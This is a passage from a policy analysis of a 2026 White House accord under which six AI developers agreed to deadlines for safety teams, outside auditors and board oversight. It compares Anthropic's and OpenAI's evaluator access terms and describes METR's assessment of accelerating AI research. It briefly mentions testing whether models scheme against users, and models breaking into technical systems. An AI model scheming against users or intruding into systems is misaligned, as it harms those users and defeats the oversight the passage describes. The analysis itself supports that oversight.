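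On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published dates for each of them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
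| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will build technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to bring together an independent committee of directors, which will check compliance |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that by the end of December the companies are to publish a process for stopping models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways, and to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

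The News International reports that the board committees must meet by the end of January, but in Stan's list, taken from the White House statement, the companies commit only to "aim" for a meeting. Under that wording, a company that tried to find a date and failed would have kept its promise.

The deadlines mostly cover setup. A company has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the result doesn't have to be published. Larch's developer could sign a contract with an audit firm on 30 December, launch Larch in February, receive the first report in the autumn and still meet every deadline. The order is also a little awkward, since the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. An auditor who starts early could point out gaps in a draft, but someone else should then judge the finished version.

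Still, the deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and in February whether its board committee has met.

### Can companies police themselves?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He also compared the controls to "a constitution", as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports, although courts normally enforce a constitution and these controls are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The text does allow for them later, since it suggests that the four layers could eventually become law.

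The accord's supporters think a voluntary agreement can keep up with the technology better than a law can. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals for AI legislation obsolete, and Congress remains at an impasse. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer. Londono also considers it a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

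The accord has the advantage of speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed text in about a week, whereas SB 315 will not require its first audit until 2028. But the accord is only a page long and contains no penalties, which makes quick agreement easier.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics doubt that the companies' interests match the public's. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expects the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability,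 regulation and changes to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

The chemical industry's experience supports the critics. Without penalties, its Responsible Care program did not make members improve faster than other companies. The White House accord has an advantage over Responsible Care because it calls for outside auditors from the beginning, but nobody has said what happens to a company that ignores the accord.

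Rugaber and colleagues also point out that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised, or had already committed to it. An outside firm had already reviewed Anthropic's procedures, and OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. The accord would probably change more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a danger threshold to the decision to deploy. If xAI has an auditor and a working board committee by February, the accord will have led to changes that years of published advice had not.

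State law could also unintentionally make the accord partly enforceable. If a company copies the accord's four layers into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for not following them. Careful lawyers may therefore advise companies to leave the accord's promises out of their frameworks.

Lawsuits also put pressure on developers. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts hold developers responsible for what their models do during testing, directors will have a strong financial reason to read an auditor's report. Judges would have to apply older laws to a new kind of accident, which could take years.

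### Who counts as an auditor

The accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not define one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it sets no qualifications, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might let a skilled team examine everything, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and have it confirm only that a few of them work.

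Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the complaint is still a good one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Without minimum standards, a developer that wants an easy audit can look for the cheapest offer. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors who depend on the company they are checking will often tell it what it wants to hear.

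The work also needs two kinds of skill. Technical evaluators know how to get a model to show dangerous abilities, while traditional auditors know how to check whether a company followed its procedures and whether its records support what managers say. A technical evaluator might discover that Larch can break into a power company's network without noticing that an executive had waived the rule against releasing it. A traditional auditor could find the waiver but would struggle to judge the hacking test.

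Some organisations have begun to combine audits with technical tests. Desai describes a joint service from an American accountants' association and the company AIUC, which pairs an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. That is four times as often as Illinois will require, but a developer could still replace a model between tests.

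The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might eventually certify auditors. The companies have until 31 December to hire them, so they will probably have to choose before anyone has set the qualifications.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI offer

An auditor's usefulness depends on what it can see and what it can publish. Anthropic described its arrangements with auditors in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in mid-November.

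| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Enough for the work agreed with each assessor |
| Scope | A standing role, which Anthropic likens to that of resident bank examiners | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
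| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger because someone with an employee's access can follow up a stray remark in a meeting or a strange result in a shared document. An assessor with an agreed scope may have to ignore such clues. For example, if OpenAI asked an assessor to study whether a model deceives its users, and the assessor saw signs that the company had rushed its biological tests, the assessor might have no right to look further.

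OpenAI's approach also has an advantage, because its four assessors have different specialities and so are less likely to share a blind spot. Goodfire, for example, studies how models work internally, while Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme against their users. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

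METR appears in both columns, so it can compare two rival companies from the inside, which almost nobody else can do. But if METR's methods have a weakness, both companies' checks may share it.

OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter a lot close to a launch. If an assessor finished a critical report four days before OpenAI released a model and agreed to wait a month, millions of people would be using the model by the time the report came out. The assessor can refuse, since OpenAI can only request the delay, but an organisation that hopes to be invited back may feel less able to do so.

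Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Resident examiners are officials who work inside a large bank for long periods, and their agency can legally order the bank to change what it does. METR has no such power. Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR used this kind of access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

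METR also reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* and judged that it had understated this acceleration, although the assessment had gone through the company's full internal process. The acceleration matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research. If models improve twice as fast, the company has half as long to prepare safeguards for each new level of ability.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not say so and may have reached the same view by itself.

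The episode also shows how much a company can hide with redactions that it considers narrow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This may well be a good reason, since details of how to accelerate AI research would be valuable to a less careful rival. But readers can see little of the evidence behind METR's conclusion, so they have to trust METR as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

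That is an improvement, because METR isn't trying to sell the models. A second evaluator could improve matters further by reading the same unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it agreed with METR. It would see no more of Anthropic's secrets than METR's staff already do.

Trump said in September that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because of their complexity. METR's report suggests that skilled outsiders can learn a lot if a company lets them in. But the report concerned the overall pace of progress, so it is not evidence that an embedded auditor could delay a particular launch.

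### Somebody who has to fix the fault

Congress could make such access compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supported it in September. Amodei had proposed similar evaluators, who could verify that companies kept their safety commitments. Musk preferred that rival companies, including three or four Chinese developers, test one another's models before release, though each would then be handing its best model to its competitors.

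Unlike the present arrangements, a legal duty would prevent a developer from dismissing its evaluators for being too critical and carrying on without any. It would also cover companies that have shown less interest in outside evaluation.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, thinks giving outside testers access is not enough. They can find a fault before it reaches the public, but they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen lists agreed ways of measuring risk, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about a failed check, a duty to correct the fault, and a clear division of responsibilities. Bogen warns that without these, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

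Suppose an auditor discovers two weeks before Larch's launch that the hacking tests left out the kind of attack at which the model is best. What happens next depends on which rules apply:

- Under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI offer, the auditor can tell the company and publish a report, perhaps with parts removed or after a delay.
- Under the accord, the internal team and the board committee should make sure that the company corrects the tests, but they have no deadline and face no penalty.
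- Under SB 53, the attorney general can act if the company has broken its own framework, though a vague framework may not cover the fault at all.
- Under the EU's AI Act, officials can order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, provided they learn about the fault and act quickly enough.

Only the last of these gives someone outside the company the power to insist on a correction, and even then the launch may come first. Legislators could close much of this gap without writing any technical standards. They could require a developer to answer every serious finding in writing before releasing the model. The developer would have to either correct the fault or have the members of the board committee accept the risk in their names, with a copy to the regulator.
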